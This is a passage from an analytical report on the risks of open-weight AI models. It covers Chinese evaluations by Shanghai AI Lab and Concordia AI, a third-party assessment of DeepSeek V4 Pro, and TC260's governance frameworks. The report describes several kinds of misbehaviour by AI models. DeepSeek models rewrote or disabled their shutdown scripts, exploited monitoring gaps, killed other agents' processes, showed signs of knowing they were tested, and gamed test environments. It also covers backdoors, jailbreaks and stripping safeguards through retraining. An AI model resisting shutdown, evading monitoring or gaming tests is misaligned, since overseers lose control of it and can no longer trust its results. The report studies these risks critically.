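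Tse and colleagues give Z.ai's GLM-5.3, released in August 2026, as an example of the yellow-zone approach. Z.ai cited dual-use risks, meaning that the same abilities can help or harm. It first had vetted security partners test the model in controlled settings, then widened access through a hosted service. It published the full weights after completing its safety evaluations and preparations. Z.ai is a co-author, so this is the company's account of its own conduct. The staged release gave defenders time, but the restrictions ended when Z.ai published the weights.

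Tse and colleagues also want developers to re-test whatever a material change affects, and they count changes to the release mode as material, along with changes to training data, architecture and tool use. A developer that has tested a model as a hosted service should not rely on those results when it later publishes the weights.

The companion's rule for how much testing a release needs is one of its weaker parts. Open models that exceed the best closed ones get the most intensive evaluation, including outside audits. Models on a par with them get standardised tests, and models well below them get simplified ones, on the reasoning that a weaker model adds little marginal risk. But the best closed models keep improving, and an open model can be far behind them and still be dangerous. If a closed model became able to guide a novice through making a pathogen, an open model with half that ability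 would count as well below the frontier. It might get only a simplified test, which could miss that it belongs in the yellow zone.

### Which models the laboratory tested

Both technical reports use "open-source" for any model with downloadable weights. The 2025 set was mostly open and the 2026 set almost evenly split:

| Technical report | Open-weight models | Closed models |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | DeepSeek-V3-0324 and R1-0528; Qwen-2.5 (7b, 32b, 72b), QwQ-32b and Qwen-3 (8b, 32b); Llama-3.1 (8b, 70b, 405b) and Llama-3.3-70b; Mistral-small-3.1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o, o4-mini |
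| February 2026 | Kimi-K2, Seed-OSS-36B, MiniMax-M2.1, GLM-4.7, Hunyuan-A13B, Gemma-3-27B, Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-max, Doubao-seed-1.8, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 |

The second row comes from version 1.5 of the evaluations, reported in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026). The paper's introduction to the models still mentions DeepSeek, but its table of 13 models includes none from DeepSeek. The laboratory's DeepSeek results therefore date from July 2025 and concern models that DeepSeek released that spring. Version 1.5 does include one open and one closed model each from Alibaba (Qwen3-235B and Qwen3-max) and ByteDance.

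Liu and colleagues explain that open models now need more attention because they handled about a third of all text processed in late 2025 on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models. That figure doesn't include models that people run on their own machines.

For the July report, Shanghai AI Lab first measured general ability, since it treats skills such as coding and reasoning as part of the enabling capability. These are some of the results, as percentages:

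| Model | Release | Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | Olympiad programming (USACO) | Multi-step assistant tasks (GAIA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | Open | 69.7 | 47.9 | 50.3 |
| Qwen-3-32b | Open | 68.2 | 17.3 | 26.1 |
| Llama-3.1-405b | Open | 54.4 | 6.5 | 12.1 |
| o4-mini | Closed | 77.8 | 62.9 | 61.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Closed | 73.2 | 44.6 | 36.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Closed | 72.2 | 27.7 | 52.7 |

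R1 was the strongest open model on the programming and assistant tasks, where it came close to the closed models or beat some of them. It matched or beat o4-mini on five of the 11 benchmarks with published scores. But the laboratory describes o4-mini as a small model in OpenAI's range, so R1 was probably further behind the best closed models than the table suggests. Some scores also look noisy. For example, Qwen-3-8b got 34.5% on the programming test, about twice as much as the larger Qwen-3-32b.

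The laboratory combines such results into one capability score. It first rescales each benchmark so that the worst model tested gets 0 and the best gets 1:

rescaled score = (model's score − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score).

Shanghai AI Laboratory rescales each benchmark so that the lowest-scoring model it tested gets 0 and the highest gets 1. To calculate the capability score, it then averages the general benchmarks, averages any that are specific to the risk in question, and gives the two averages equal weight. On GAIA the lowest score was 4.9 and the highest 61.2, so R1's 50.3 becomes 45.4 / 56.3, or about 0.81. If the laboratory had also tested a model that scored 90, R1's 50.3 would have become 45.4 / 85.1, or about 0.53. The capability score is useful for ranking one group of models, but because it depends on which other models were tested, it cannot serve as a yellow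 line, and readers can't compare it between the two reports.

### Cyber offence

Shanghai AI Laboratory distinguishes two ways AI could add to cyberattacks. AI could help a person attack, which the laboratory calls uplift, or carry out the attack by itself.

To measure uplift, the laboratory used 40 professional-level capture-the-flag tasks from the CyBench benchmark, in which a contestant breaks into a system to find a hidden string of text. Each model controlled a computer loaded with standard hacking tools inside an isolated environment, and could use the internet without restriction and install more software. It read the result of each action before choosing the next. The laboratory imagined an attacker with partial knowledge who uses the model to exploit known flaws faster.

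No model, open or closed, crossed the yellow line for cyber offence in July 2025. But the newer models had lower safety scores in this area, and the laboratory asked researchers to watch the trend.

In February 2026, Liu and colleagues found that success in these exercises rose strongly with general reasoning ability. Models quickly solved tasks of low and medium difficulty but consistently failed those that needed long planning or complex reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code). They tended to succeed on the first try or not at all, because they were poor at correcting their own mistakes. The link with reasoning suggests that an open model's hacking ability should rise with its general ability, whether or not its developer intends it.

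To test autonomous attacks, Liu and colleagues expanded the PACEbench benchmark to 32 environments in four scenarios. Of the environments, 17 are new and more complex. A model must analyse a weakness and produce a working attack without human help, which is closer to a real break-in than solving a single puzzle.

These findings quickly became dated because the evaluation period closed on 31 January 2026, before AISI recorded a jump in closed models' cyber ability in April. If open models stay less than a year behind closed ones, their developers can't rely on the limits that Liu and colleagues observed.

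The exercises also lack the baseline needed to measure marginal risk. The model works through the tasks by itself, so nobody attempts the same attack with and without it. Shanghai AI Lab nevertheless says the exercises allow a precise measurement of how much AI adds to a user's practical ability. A model that solves a task might save an expert ten minutes or let a beginner do something they couldn't do before. The trial of 153 novices in biology had a comparison group for this reason. Testing both open and closed models does provide one baseline, but it compares their abilities, not their risks, like the last row of the table in the fraud example.

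### Biology and chemistry

The July report tests models on biology and chemistry with three kinds of task. In one, models look for errors in laboratory protocols. The other two test hazardous knowledge and reasoning in biology and chemistry respectively, and record how often models refuse to share such information. Shanghai AI Lab could not rule out that most models were in the yellow zone, and said that firmer claims would need detailed threat modelling and deeper assessment. As with persuasion, "most" must include at least five open models.

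This uncertainty affects closed and open-weight releases differently. A closed provider that cannot rule out the yellow zone can add a filter and remove it later if the worry proves groundless. An open-weight developer has to settle the question before release. The companion requires the risk to be broadly acceptable before full release, so a developer who followed it strictly could not publish the weights while still unable to rule out the yellow zone.

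Further training can remove an open model's refusals and leave its knowledge intact, so the model's knowledge score is a better guide to the risk of publishing its weights than its refusals are. An assessment that gives credit for refusals will make an open model look safer than it is.

Knowledge tests, such as finding a mistake in a written protocol, can show that a model understands a procedure but not that a novice could carry it out at a bench, which Hong and colleagues tested. The laboratory's caution about drawing conclusions from its tests was therefore reasonable.

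Version 1.5, the February 2026 update by Liu and colleagues, covers cyber offence, persuasion, deception, uncontrolled AI research and self-replication. It has no new biology or chemistry results for Kimi-K2, GLM-4.7 or Qwen3-235B. This is the most important gap in the laboratory's evidence on open weights, because the laboratory was least sure about biology and chemistry in 2025. AI45Lab's project page lists version 1.5 as the current release, but the evaluations behind that version ended months before version 2.0 of the framework appeared.

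### Self-replication

In the self-replication test, an AI agent has to set up a complete working copy of itself on another machine, including its weights, its program code and the software it needs to run, without human supervision. In July 2025, Shanghai AI Lab put most models in the green zone and several reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, in the yellow zone. In February 2026, Liu and colleagues added a scenario in which the agent has limited resources and faces repeated threats of termination.

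The same score could mean different things for open and closed models. To copy itself elsewhere, an agent running on a closed model would have to get the weights out of its developer's guarded computers, which is the hardest step. An agent running on an open model could simply download its weights, although it would still need to find and control a machine large enough to run the copy.

Tse and colleagues nevertheless leave loss of control out of the risks that open release makes worse, for lack of substantial evidence. The test results are consistent with that choice, since a successful copy in a laboratory doesn't show that open models escape control more often in practice. But an agent with open weights can copy itself without stealing them, which is a reason to look for such evidence. One test would be to run the same agent twice, once with its weights available to download and once with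 access to them restricted.

### What the tests did to the models

Tests of open-weight models should run them as a hostile user would, and Shanghai AI Lab partly did this. It ran most open models on its own machines, without any provider's filters. For Llama-3.1-405b and both DeepSeek models, it used vendors' hosted services, as it did for every closed model.

Limited memory is the likely reason. The laboratory had eight Nvidia A100 processors, with at most 640 gigabytes of memory in total. DeepSeek's 685 billion weights take up 685 gigabytes even at one byte each. The same hardware limit makes the largest open models harder to misuse, though a determined group could rent more processors.

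The Qwen results therefore apply to the weights as Alibaba published them, with their trained refusals and no outside filter. The DeepSeek results come from a vendor's service, and if the vendor filtered requests, R1 could have looked safer in the tests than it would be on a private machine.

Every open model on both lists is a version its developer released, and none had been retrained by others to remove refusals. This probably matters less for cyber offence than for biology and chemistry, because capture-the-flag exercises are legitimate and a model has little reason to refuse them. Tse and colleagues write that ordinary tests, which look only at a model's answers, show the minimum a modified model could do. To estimate the maximum, an evaluator has to modify the model as an attacker would. OpenAI did this before it released gpt-oss.

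Tse and colleagues also cite research in which removing safeguards increased dangerous ability more in larger models. If that holds for Chinese models, the laboratory's tests would understate the risk most for the largest ones, such as DeepSeek's models and the trillion-parameter Kimi-K2.

Version 1.5 comes closest to examining downstream modification in its work on emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a little flawed material becomes dishonest in unrelated areas. Liu and colleagues report that contaminating as little as 1–5% of the data was enough to cause this. The finding is directly relevant to open-weight models because thousands of people adapt them with data that the original developer never sees. But the experiment measures accidental dishonesty, not how far an attacker could get by deliberately training a model to help with a weapon.

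### Which mitigations survive a download

Version 1.5 also tests ways to reduce the risks it measures. Whether they help with open models depends on where each one acts:

| Mitigation | Where it acts | After someone downloads the model |
|---|---|---|
| Automated contests between attacking and defending AI | The software under attack | Still protects any system whose owner uses it |
| Training models to resist persuasion | The weights | Comes with the copy, but further training can weaken it |
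| Reducing flawed examples in training data | The data used to adapt the model | Depends on whoever adapts the model next |
| Safety reminders and rules in the prompt | The instructions given to an agent | The user can delete them |

The contests remain the most useful measure when model weights are open. Liu and colleagues set a "red team" of attacking models against a "blue team" that repairs software flaws, and report that repeated rounds raised the rate of successful repairs. The repaired software is harder to attack whichever model the attacker uses, including an open one with no refusals, and defenders could also use open models to repair flaws. In the companion's terms, this raises societal resilience but leaves the model as dangerous as before, so it helps only where people install the repairs.

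The training to resist persuasion cut a measure of opinion shift in the models by up to 62.36%, without reducing their general ability. This protection is useful to a company whose AI agents deal with strangers, so the company has good reason to keep it in place. It would not stop a propagandist from using a different open model to persuade people.

Cleaner data improved honesty only marginally, and whoever fine-tunes a downloaded model chooses the data. Liu and colleagues found that, even in tests the laboratory controlled, prompted reminders gave only superficial protection against agents that develop unsafe behavior as they accumulate memories and tools. A closed provider can at least keep the reminders in place, which the developer of an open-weight model cannot do once someone else is running it.

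Tse and colleagues therefore put more weight on measures taken before training ends. They favour filtering dangerous material out of the training data, but warn that a user can still give the finished model the missing information through a document or a search tool. Researchers have also tried, only at small scale so far, to confine selected abilities to separate modules that a developer could withhold at release. Developers could also encrypt the weights so that the model can be run or changed only after authorised decryption, but this has not been demonstrated on the largest models. A developer can also ship a guard model that screens requests and answers. Anyone can switch it off, but it helps honest users avoid accidents and may deter the least skilled attackers.

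Under the companion's approach, hosting platforms such as Hugging Face and Alibaba's ModelScope would check users' identities and monitor use after a model's release. Platforms can do this only for the copies they hold, and restrictions on use are often lost when someone uploads a modified version. Tse and colleagues suggest that developers study abuse of comparable closed services to infer how people may be misusing open models where developers cannot observe it. Open-weight developers would then depend partly on closed competitors for information about criminal use.

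## Concordia AI's monitoring of open and closed models

Concordia AI, which co-authored the framework with Shanghai AI Laboratory, runs the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform to track whether each developer's models are getting safer. The laboratory's own results cannot show this because it tested one set of models in July 2025 and a different set by February 2026. The platform tests models from leading developers in China and abroad in four domains: cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control.

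The platform's first report covered the third quarter of 2025 and 15 developers, including DeepSeek, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Concordia AI argued that developers' assessments of their own models follow no common standard and lack independent checks, and that one-off external tests miss changes over time.

### How the platform scores a model

The platform tests models in each domain with benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. Some measure whether a model can do something dangerous, such as exploit a software flaw or find the fault in a laboratory protocol. Others measure whether it refuses harmful requests, answers honestly, or resists jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past refusals. Concordia AI summarises the results in a Capability Score and a Safety Score, and combines the two in a Risk Index. A very capable model can still have a low Risk Index if its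 Safety Score is high.

Concordia AI also compares models without merging the two scores. It puts a model on what it calls the Risk Pareto Frontier if no other model is both more capable and less safe. With C for the Capability Score and S for the Safety Score, model *i* is on the frontier when there is no model *j* for which

C(j) > C(i) and S(j) < S(i).

Unlike the frontier, an index requires someone to decide how many points of safety make up for ten points of capability.

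That decision matters a great deal for open weights, because the Safety Score mostly measures behaviour that further training can remove. A simple made-up index, using the same two scores as Concordia AI's own formula, shows how large the effect can be. It defines risk as C × (1 − S/100), with both scores running from 0 to 100.

| Model | Capability | Safety | Invented index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model, as its provider runs it | 80 | 85 | 12 |
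| Open model, as its developer published it | 60 | 80 | 12 |
| The same open model after someone removes its refusals | 60 | 10 | 54 |

The two models have the same index on the day of release. A week later, somebody posts an altered copy of the open model, and the copy's index is four and a half times as high. Jailbreaks can also lower the closed model's safety score. If a patient attacker got that score down to 60, the closed model's index would be 32, but the provider could then notice the attack and fix the weakness.

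So an index that takes an open model's Safety Score at face value describes the model as an ordinary, honest user would find it.

### The first report, late 2025

Concordia AI found that the highest Risk Index recorded for any model rose in all four domains over a year, by 31% in cyber offence, 38% in biology, 17% in chemistry and 50% in loss of control. This record can only rise or stay level, and it reflects only the riskiest models, so the typical model may have changed much less. The record is still the right measure for open-weight models, because the riskiest model stays in circulation after its developer releases a safer one.

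The indices for DeepSeek and Qwen, China's two best-known open developers, spiked early and then fell in cyber offence, biology and chemistry, as did those for MiniMax, another Chinese developer. The GPT and Claude families stayed low throughout. Tencent's Hunyuan rose steeply in biology, and Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, rose sharply in loss of control.

A developer's index can fall because its newer models are less capable or because they behave more safely. Developers seldom release less capable successors, so safer behaviour probably explains most of the decline at DeepSeek and Qwen. This is progress for people who use the new models without modifying them, but it does much less to stop attackers, who can download an older model from the time of the spike.

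In Concordia AI's main comparison of open and closed models, the very best models were mostly closed, but across the broader field the two groups were similar in both capability and safety. The exception was biology, where open models scored notably lower. That suggests less danger if the gap is in the Capability Score, but more if it is in the Safety Score.

Concordia AI described open and closed models as "similar across the field", while the International AI Safety Report estimated that the best open model is "less than a year behind" the best closed one. Both can be true, because Concordia AI was describing models in general. Attackers will look for the most capable model they can get to comply, so the gap between the best models is a better indicator of marginal risk than the similarity between typical ones.

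In cyber offence, the best scores climbed quickly within a year:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Best score a year earlier | Best score in the first report |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Cyber | Knowledge useful for cyberattacks | 68.9 | 88.0 |
| CyberSecEval2 (vulnerability exploitation) | Exploiting software flaws | 55.4 | 91.7 |
| CyBench | Capture-the-flag exercises | 25.0 | 40.0 |

CyBench, which Shanghai AI Laboratory also used, has 40 tasks. If Concordia AI ran all of them, the number solved by the best model rose from 10 to 16. On the other two tests, the best models were already approaching the maximum score, so those tests can show little further progress.

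The platform's safety benchmarks in biology and chemistry record how often a model turns down harmful requests. Few models did so reliably:

| Benchmark | Models that refused more than 80% of harmful requests | Models with the weakest refusals |
|---|---|---|
| SciKnowEval (biology) | 40% | 35% refused fewer than half |
| SOSBench-Bio | 15% | 35% refused fewer than a fifth |
| SOSBench-Chem | 30% | 25% refused fewer than two-fifths |

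Two in five models passed the 80% mark on one biology test, compared with about one in seven on the other, although both tests measure the same safeguards. A developer's Safety Score therefore depends partly on which benchmarks Concordia AI picks and how it weights them.

Jailbreaks were a separate weakness. On StrongReject, which tests models against 31 ways of getting past refusals, 40% of models scored above 80 out of 100 and a fifth scored below 60. Only the Claude and GPT families, and not DeepSeek or Qwen, stayed above 80 throughout. On MASK, a test of honesty, only four models scored above 80 and 30% scored below 50. Concordia AI treats dishonesty as an early warning of loss of control because a model that misreports its abilities or actions is hard to supervise.

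Concordia AI also found that reasoning models were far more capable than models that answer straight away, but about equally safe. Reasoning models made up most of the Risk Pareto Frontier.

The best models had caught up with human experts on several biology benchmarks. Four models, including OpenAI's o4-mini, beat experts at finding faults in laboratory protocols, and two beat them at planning gene-cloning experiments. GPT-5 scored 71.5 on reading DNA and protein sequences, below the experts' 79.

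Hong and colleagues' trial gives reason to doubt that such models can turn a novice into a competent biologist. Its novices used leading models from the same summer but did not finish the core tasks significantly more often than the comparison group. The platform has no comparison group, so a rise in its index is not an estimate of marginal risk.

### The two editions of 2026

Concordia AI released its report for the first quarter of 2026 on 29 May. The headline in its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, was that risk trends were diverging, with safeguards against misuse improving while safety on loss of control had stagnated.

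For open models the good half of that finding is worth less than it is for closed ones, because attackers can undo the improvement.

Loss of control is different because it can happen without anyone intending harm. A company that downloads a Qwen model to handle its paperwork does not want to make it deceptive or hard to stop, but it will most likely run the model as published, so any such tendencies the developer left in the weights will matter. The lack of progress on loss of control affects both open and closed models.

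Version 2.0 of the platform followed on 19 July at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. On 12 August, Concordia AI announced that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold.

That is a far bigger jump than the 17% to 50% of the first report. Some of it is surely real, since AISI recorded a jump in cyber ability in April. But the best models already scored around 90 on the tests behind the index, so capability gains alone are unlikely to have raised it severalfold. Harder tests or a new scale may account for part of the increase. Charting the index from 2025 to 2026 would therefore require first checking that both versions measure the same thing.

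Crossing a threshold on the index also differs from crossing a yellow line in the framework Concordia AI wrote with Shanghai AI Laboratory, because a yellow line depends on users and controls as well as capability.

### An outside evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro

Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), published in late November, examines one model in more depth than the platform, which follows many. V4 Pro 0813 is DeepSeek's flagship open-weight model, and "0813" refers to its release date, 13 August. The assessment covers the platform's four domains and adds harmful manipulation. It compares the model with its April predecessor, two other Chinese models (Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3) and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol.

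DeepSeek commissioned and paid for the work. According to Concordia AI, the fee was agreed in advance and did not depend on the results, and DeepSeek had no right to review, revise or veto the findings. *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* (Stan, 2026) repeats remarks from the *South China Morning Post* in which Cheng Yuan, one of the evaluators, called third-party independence "key in raising trust in evaluation results". An evaluator that hopes for more commissions still has some reason to be gentle, but these results were awkward enough for DeepSeek that the evaluation seems to have stayed independent.

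The timing is a bigger problem than the money, because the evaluation appeared more than three months after the release, too late to influence whether DeepSeek published the weights. Stan notes that Tencent had two safety firms test its Hy4 model before release.

Concordia AI judged V4 Pro's dangerous capabilities to be below those of the best closed and best open models in every domain. The main misuse concerns were in cyberattacks and biology. V4 Pro can help a user find and exploit software flaws, but it can't carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. In biology, it beats human baselines on some benchmarks and may make it easier to troubleshoot laboratory work or interpret genetic sequences. It knows a good deal of chemistry, but other models in the group perform better. Its attempts at covert manipulation are easier to spot than its predecessor's. It also avoids persuading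 people on harmful topics in many more cases than its predecessor did, but in clearly fewer cases than the other models.

V4 Pro adds little compared with the best open model available in November. But DeepSeek's decision to release it should be judged against the models anyone could download on 13 August, the day it came out. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages that month and published its weights last. If the weights came out after V4 Pro, the open models available on 13 August may have been weaker than those Concordia AI used for comparison.

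### The shutdown script

Most of the press coverage focused on V4 Pro rewriting shutdown scripts to avoid being shut down. It did this in 40% of relevant cases when tested without guardrails, the protections that a provider runs around the model, and in 12% with them. The figures on Concordia AI's own page match those in press accounts such as ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026).

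Faisal (2026), in *DeepSeek's V4 Pro Rewrote Its Own Shutdown Script*, reports that the evaluators gave the model a job in a simulated workplace that contained a script for switching the model off once the job was done. In one run the model edited the script to print "shutdown suppressed" and carried on working.

The 40% is a share of test cases built to give the model this opportunity, so it doesn't predict how often the model would resist an ordinary user. Faisal points out that the public summary leaves out the number of cases, the prompts and the permissions the model had. Without the number of cases, readers can't judge whether the difference could be due to chance. With 25 runs in each condition, the percentages would mean 10 rewrites against 3, which falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. With 100 runs in each, the difference would be very unlikely to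 be due to chance.

Faisal also reports that in 80% of the unguarded shutdown runs, the model showed signs of knowing it was being tested. If both percentages refer to the same runs, at least half of the rewrites, and possibly all, came in runs with such signs.

This could make the 40% figure too high, if a model takes the situation for an exercise and does things it wouldn't do in a real one, or too low, if a model suspects it is being watched and behaves better than usual. Concordia AI asks readers to interpret the result with care, and Faisal adds that the researchers warn against reading intent into it.

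A month earlier, Fangcun AI, another Beijing-based group, had found something similar in a different DeepSeek model, V4.1-Flash-1017. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that the model had stronger safety controls than earlier versions but could disable software meant to shut it down and exploit gaps in monitoring. Blanco's *DeepSeek desactiva su propio apagado en 39% de tests* (2026) reports that it disabled the shutdown script in 39% of tests when it was only warned that shutdown was coming. The rate dropped to between 2% and 2.6% when the model was explicitly told to allow the shutdown. In some runs, it killed other agents' processes to get more memory.

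The 39% and 40% figures are probably close by coincidence, since the models and the tests differed. The effect of the instruction suggests that much of the behaviour comes from a model continuing its task when nobody has told it that stopping takes priority. An honest user of downloaded weights can write that instruction as easily as DeepSeek can. The instruction may not keep working throughout a long task, though, since Liu and colleagues found such reminders superficial.

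### Why the comparison matters for open weights

Testing the same model with and without guardrails approximates the two ways people access it, through a guarded service or as downloaded weights.

| How someone uses V4 Pro | What protects against misbehaviour | Shutdown script rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| Through a service with guardrails | Trained behaviour and guardrails | 12% of cases |
| From published weights, unaltered | Trained behaviour | 40%, measured through a service without guardrails |
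| From weights that someone has retrained to do harm | Whatever the person leaves in place | Not tested |

The first two rows differ only in the protections applied to the same model. The 28-percentage-point difference between them therefore roughly estimates how much DeepSeek adds to this one risk by publishing the weights instead of offering the model only as a guarded service, which a comparison between different models cannot show. The behaviour becomes more than three times as common. This difference is still not the full marginal risk, because Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 would be available whatever DeepSeek did, and people who host an open model can add their own guardrails.

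The jailbreak tests support the same conclusion. Under adaptive attacks, in which the attacker adjusts each attempt to the model's last answer, V4 Pro's safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the domain. Guardrails increased the model's robustness by 18.2 to 47.3 points. The gain was largest in biology, so people who download the weights lose the most protection there. Biology is also one of the two domains where Concordia AI was most worried about misuse.

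With guardrails on, V4 Pro was as safe as comparable open models or safer. DeepSeek can fairly claim this for its hosted service, but the result doesn't show how safe the weights themselves are. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that safeguards hardly hindered British evaluators' work on recent open-weight models, although V4 Pro occasionally refused requests.

Concordia AI makes the general point that "lower dangerous capabilities do not necessarily mean lower deployment risk." About a week after the evaluation came out, DeepSeek made testing without guardrails part of its rules for releasing weights.

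The shutdown result is also relevant to Tse and colleagues' decision not to include loss of control among the risks that open release makes worse. Brian Tse is also an author of the V4 Pro evaluation, and both documents date from November.

The model interfered with its own shutdown more than three times as often without a provider's protections, which looks like the kind of evidence they had found lacking. But the result comes from one model in one kind of test, so it reopens the question without settling it. The model could access the script, whereas a sensible operator can also stop a program from outside. The model also often identified the situation as a possible test. Concordia AI found that it had only limited ability to copy itself, improve itself or act covertly over long periods, the abilities that would make resistance to shutdown dangerous.

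### What the evaluators could not do from outside

Concordia AI tested V4 Pro as a black box, sending requests through an interface and reading the responses without inspecting or changing the weights. This method suits a closed model because outsiders have the same access, but it leaves out the most important attack on an open model, which is further training.

The adaptive jailbreaks are no substitute for tests that modify the weights, because they leave the weights unchanged. The reported drop of 40 to 65 points therefore comes from a fairly mild form of attack. As with Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests of R1, any filter the service left on would also have made the model look safer than the weights are on their own.

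Concordia AI's own framework for open models calls for that test. By that standard, the evaluation gives a lower bound on the risk from V4 Pro's weights and cannot place them in the green zone. DeepSeek published the weights months before the framework existed, so it broke no rule. Because the weights are public, Concordia AI or anyone else with enough hardware could still run the missing test.

Another weakness of standard benchmarks, shared by the platform, is that many are public. Their questions can end up in training data, and a model may then reproduce an answer it could not have worked out. Concordia AI checked V4 Pro for this contamination and read the test logs. The evaluators saw a tendency to search directly for answers or exploit weaknesses in the test environment, though few exact shortcuts were available. This behavior inflates scores on a biology test but is harder to classify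 on a hacking test, because finding unintended ways into a system is a large part of hacking.

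## China's AI Safety Governance Framework on open-source models

The *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), from China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, warns that people can remove an open model's safeguards and that nobody can repair every copy. The warning is general and takes up one sentence in a list of model risks. Two months later, Concordia AI measured the same weakness in DeepSeek's V4 Pro, testing how much protection the model loses without guardrails. The framework's two earlier editions approached open models differently.

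### Three editions in two years

TC260 published version 1.0 of its *AI Safety Governance Framework* on 9 September 2024. Version 2.0 followed on 15 September 2025 and version 3.0 on 14 September 2026, both during China's annual cybersecurity week.

| Edition | Hazards relevant to open models | How TC260 grades risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (2024) | Developers who reuse a base model inherit its security flaws | No grading principles |
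| 2.0 (2025) | Flaws spread from open base models, and criminals can train malicious models more easily | By level of intelligence, nature of application and scale of application |
| 3.0 (2026) | People can remove, weaken or bypass safeguards, and nobody can repair all copies | By application scenario, level of intelligence and scale, with measures matched to the grade |

The 2024 warning concerned base models in general, open or closed. Version 2.0, a year later, treated open release as a separate subject. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, call version 2.0 the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open weights. According to China Daily, the preface lists the open release of capable lightweight models as one reason for the update, because such releases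 had made AI much easier to deploy.

SESEC, a European office that follows Chinese standards, reports in *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* that the second edition kept the first edition's structure but added finer risk classes and new grading principles. The third edition also keeps that structure. According to the official release notice, Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the "core logic" is still to classify risks and then address them with technical measures and broader governance.

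All three editions are guidance, although AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, marks the first as "enacted" in its entry *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0 (TC260)*. The guidance still matters because the Cyberspace Administration of China backs it. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that the yearly updates help this regulator keep its influence. Sheehan and Singer compare version 2.0 to the voluntary AI risk framework from NIST, the American standards institute, but expect China to turn its guidance into binding standards much faster.

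Companies also help write the framework. Sheehan and Singer found that the acknowledgements of version 2.0 list Huawei and Alibaba, which publishes the open-weight Qwen models. TC260 can therefore consult people who know how open models spread, and at least one large open-weight developer has a say in how the committee describes the risks of those models.

### How a flaw in a base model spreads

Version 2.0 of the framework lists two hazards of open models. The first is that defects in a base model spread to everything built on it and worsen in the process.

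Few organisations train a language model from scratch. Most take a base model that someone else has published, fine-tune it on their own examples, and put the result into a product. Fine-tuning is usually light compared with the original training, so much of the base model's behaviour survives, including faults nobody was looking for. Such a fault might be a back door (a hidden trigger that makes the model misbehave) or a tendency to write insecure code. Others may then fine-tune the derivative without knowing where its behaviour came from.

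Flaws in open-weight models are harder to repair than flaws in ordinary software. When a developer fixes a code library, the programs that use it can often switch to the new version with little work. A fine-tuned model is a changed copy of the old weights, so its owner normally has to fine-tune the corrected base model and repeat the tests. Some owners will no longer have the data or the interest to do this.

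Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, report that Qwen has more than 100,000 derivatives on Hugging Face. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a flaw in a base model survives in half of 100,000 derivatives, and that one owner in five rebuilds after the developer publishes a fix:

100,000 × 0.5 × (1 − 0.2) = 40,000 derivatives still flawed.

A closed provider with the same flaw would correct its own model and every customer would get the correction.

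"Amplification" is a separate idea, that sharing a base model makes products more likely to fail together. If ten products each have a 10% chance of a serious flaw, on average one will have it, whether or not they share a base model. If each has its own base model and the flaws arise independently, the chance that all ten fail together is one in ten billion. If all ten instead inherit any flaw in a single base model, the chance is 10%. Unrelated organizations, such as a bank and a hospital, could then be vulnerable to the same attack at the same time.

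Only part of this argument is specific to open models. Ten products built on one closed model also share its flaws, so the risk of simultaneous failure comes from the model's popularity. Open release adds the problem of 40,000 copies that keep the flaw. It may also reduce the risk, since more outsiders can look for the flaw.

TC260's one remedy for this hazard in version 2.0 was to ask for stronger assessment of "security flaws propagation from foundation models and open-source models". Sheehan and Singer quote the sentence and call the technical measures on open-source risk "unsatisfying". The sentence leaves out who should assess the models, what counts as a failure and what happens after one. Still, assessment is the right kind of measure for an accidental flaw. Before release, a developer could fine-tune its own model in several ordinary ways and check whether known faults persist, which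 honest downstream developers would want to know.

A year later, in CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a Chinese state media report, Wang Zhiwei of the regulator's data and technology support centre said there was an urgent need to fill gaps in routine professional testing. He listed tests for polluted training data, back doors in open-source components and the strength of guardrails. His centre had helped to draft version 3.0. "Open-source components" (开源组件) can mean code libraries as well as models, but it can include base models with back doors, a risk raised in version 2.0. Wang's remark suggests that China doesn't yet test for such things routinely.

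### Malicious models

The other hazard listed in version 2.0 is that open base models make it "easier for criminals to train 'malicious models'", which are deliberately harmful.

Sheehan and Singer report no separate countermeasure for criminal misuse, and the call for better assessment of spreading flaws does little to address it. A criminal who fine-tunes a model to write fraudulent messages will not submit it for assessment. At most, testing before release could show the developer how easily someone else might do this, and lead the developer to withhold the weights. TC260's sentence doesn't go that far. The Carnegie criticism is stronger on criminal misuse than on inherited defects.

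A 2025 report by CAICT, a research academy under China's industry ministry, contains evidence that criminals use open-source communities. According to ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI, the report says that open-source ecosystems lower the barrier to misuse and gives the example of KawaiiGPT and other black-market tools that spread on GitHub in September 2025. This is evidence of criminals sharing ready-made tools, but it doesn't show how many of them trained a malicious model from published weights, the specific risk TC260 warned about.

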